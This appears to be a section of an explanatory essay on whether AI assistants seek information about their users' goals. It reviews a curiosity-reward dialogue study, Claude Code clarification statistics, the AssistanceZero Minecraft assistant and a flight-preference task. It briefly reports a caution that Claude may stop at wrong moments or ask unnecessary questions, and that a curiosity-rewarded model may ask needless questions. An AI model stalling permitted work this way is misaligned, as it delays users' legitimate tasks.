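*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) encourages a model to learn about its user by giving it extra reward for predicting what type of user it is talking to. In a teaching dialogue, the most successful version learned to ask about the user's type in its first turn, but the ordinary version did not. The trained models also personalised their conversations better.

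That result shows that training can make a model seek information about its user. But like Sadigh and colleagues' probing car, the model is rewarded for the learning itself, so it might ask about the user's type even if every type needed the same exercise plan.

### Coding agents in use

In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 sessions with real users of Claude Code, its programming agent, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a blog post by the software vendor Cosmic.

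Claude's higher rate of questions on complex tasks is limited evidence that it responds to ambiguity, because those tasks usually take more steps. An agent that stopped to ask at a random 1% of steps would ask in about 5% of five-step turns and 14% of fifteen-step turns. Its rate would rise similarly even if it didn't respond to ambiguity at all. Anthropic thinks the increase suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

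The reasons Claude stopped are more informative. Anthropic had Claude classify them, and the most common were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%);
- to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%);
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%);
- to ask for missing passwords or access (12%);
- to get approval before acting (11%).

An agent that took the stakes into account would ask for approval mainly before actions that were hard to undo. Anthropic scored actions for risk, but in a separate sample drawn from other companies' agents, and its post doesn't give the rate of asking at each level of risk. So the data don't show whether Claude asks more often when a mistake would matter more, or less often when the user is busy.

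Users also gave Claude information it hadn't asked for. When they interrupted it, 32% of the time it was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Claude couldn't always have known that it needed this information.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues' AssistanceZero, the working system closest to a value learner, helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. The person can see a plan of the finished house, but the assistant can't. The building area has 1,100 cells, each of which can be empty or hold one of nine kinds of block. A neural network uses the person's actions to estimate the probability of each of these ten options for every cell in the plan.

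These probabilities replace a list of complete houses, which would be far too long to write down. They are enough to evaluate a single move because the game scores blocks one at a time, with 1 point for a correct move and −1 for a wrong one. If the assistant is 70% sure that a cell should hold brick, placing brick there has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. If the person's next few moves would show what belongs in the cell, waiting raises the move's value to 1 point, minus any loss from the delay.

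The assistant plans by simulating many possible continuations of the game. In each one, it tries an action, predicts what the person will do next, and updates its probabilities as if it had seen that happen. The plan can therefore account for what the assistant would learn by letting the person go first. After training, however, the assistant built about 27% of the house with or without this search. The network had apparently learned from the planning done during training, so a trained network can sometimes replace an explicit calculation.

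Training doesn't always produce such a habit, even when the game makes it worthwhile. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, learned to build almost nothing, probably because its early moves were usually wrong and lost points. Even after the researchers changed its rewards and training, it built only about 7% of the house. Theorems about assistance games describe the best policy, but they don't guarantee a given training method will find it.

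Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero with 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitator 1.7, and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it could remove the other extra blocks.

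This is good evidence that a machine can represent uncertainty about a person's goal and use what the person does to reduce it. It is much weaker evidence that the machine seeks information, since it couldn't ask questions. It could have waited or placed a block to see how the person reacted, but the tests didn't measure whether it did either for that reason. They also didn't vary how much a mistake or a delay mattered.

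Laidlaw and colleagues have proposed using the same method for language models but haven't tested it. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task, one model would play the user, and another would judge the result. They expect a model trained this way to ask clarifying questions, especially when a task is too complicated to describe in a message or two.

### Questions about details and questions about values

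Most of the questions in these studies are about the details of a task. Trinh and colleagues required every gap to have a single correct answer, which the simulated colleague held in a list, so the test could not include someone who hadn't decided what "quick" should mean. Pu and colleagues removed details from the original instructions, so the user already knew those details too.

Dong and colleagues' flight task comes closer to values. Each simulated traveller weighs eight features, such as price and number of stops, in her own way. The agent sees five of her past choices and has to predict her next one. At the lower penalty for asking, the calculating agent, using GPT-4.1, scored 0.36 with an average of 1.49 questions, compared with 0.17 when it asked none. When it always asked a fixed number of questions, it needed four to reach the same score. At the higher penalty, it asked fewer questions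 and scored 0.29. The agent therefore weighed what it could learn about her preferences against the penalty for asking, as the test requires. Dong and colleagues add that such questions can intrude on a person's privacy, which their fixed penalty doesn't capture.

Claude Code most often stops to offer the user a choice between approaches. Some of these choices may depend on what the user values, such as whether code should run faster or be easier to maintain, but they aren't counted separately from purely technical ones. When users interrupted Claude Code, 5% of the time it was to change the requirements partway through, and some of those users may have found out what they wanted only after seeing the work.

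The flight travellers and the people building houses resemble Bob. The travellers have fixed preferences and know them, and the people building houses can see the plan. None of the experiments described here includes a user like Alice, tests whether an assistant would help her find out what she values, or lets the assistant's questions change what the user wants.

An experimenter could fill part of this gap by adapting the flight task so that the simulated traveller, like Cooke's commuter, has to try a comfortable flight to learn whether it is worth the extra money to her. An assistant that had only learned to ask questions would keep asking her for an answer she didn't have. An assistant that shared her goal would sometimes book a comfortable flight so that she could find out, much as the bandit robot let people try every arm.
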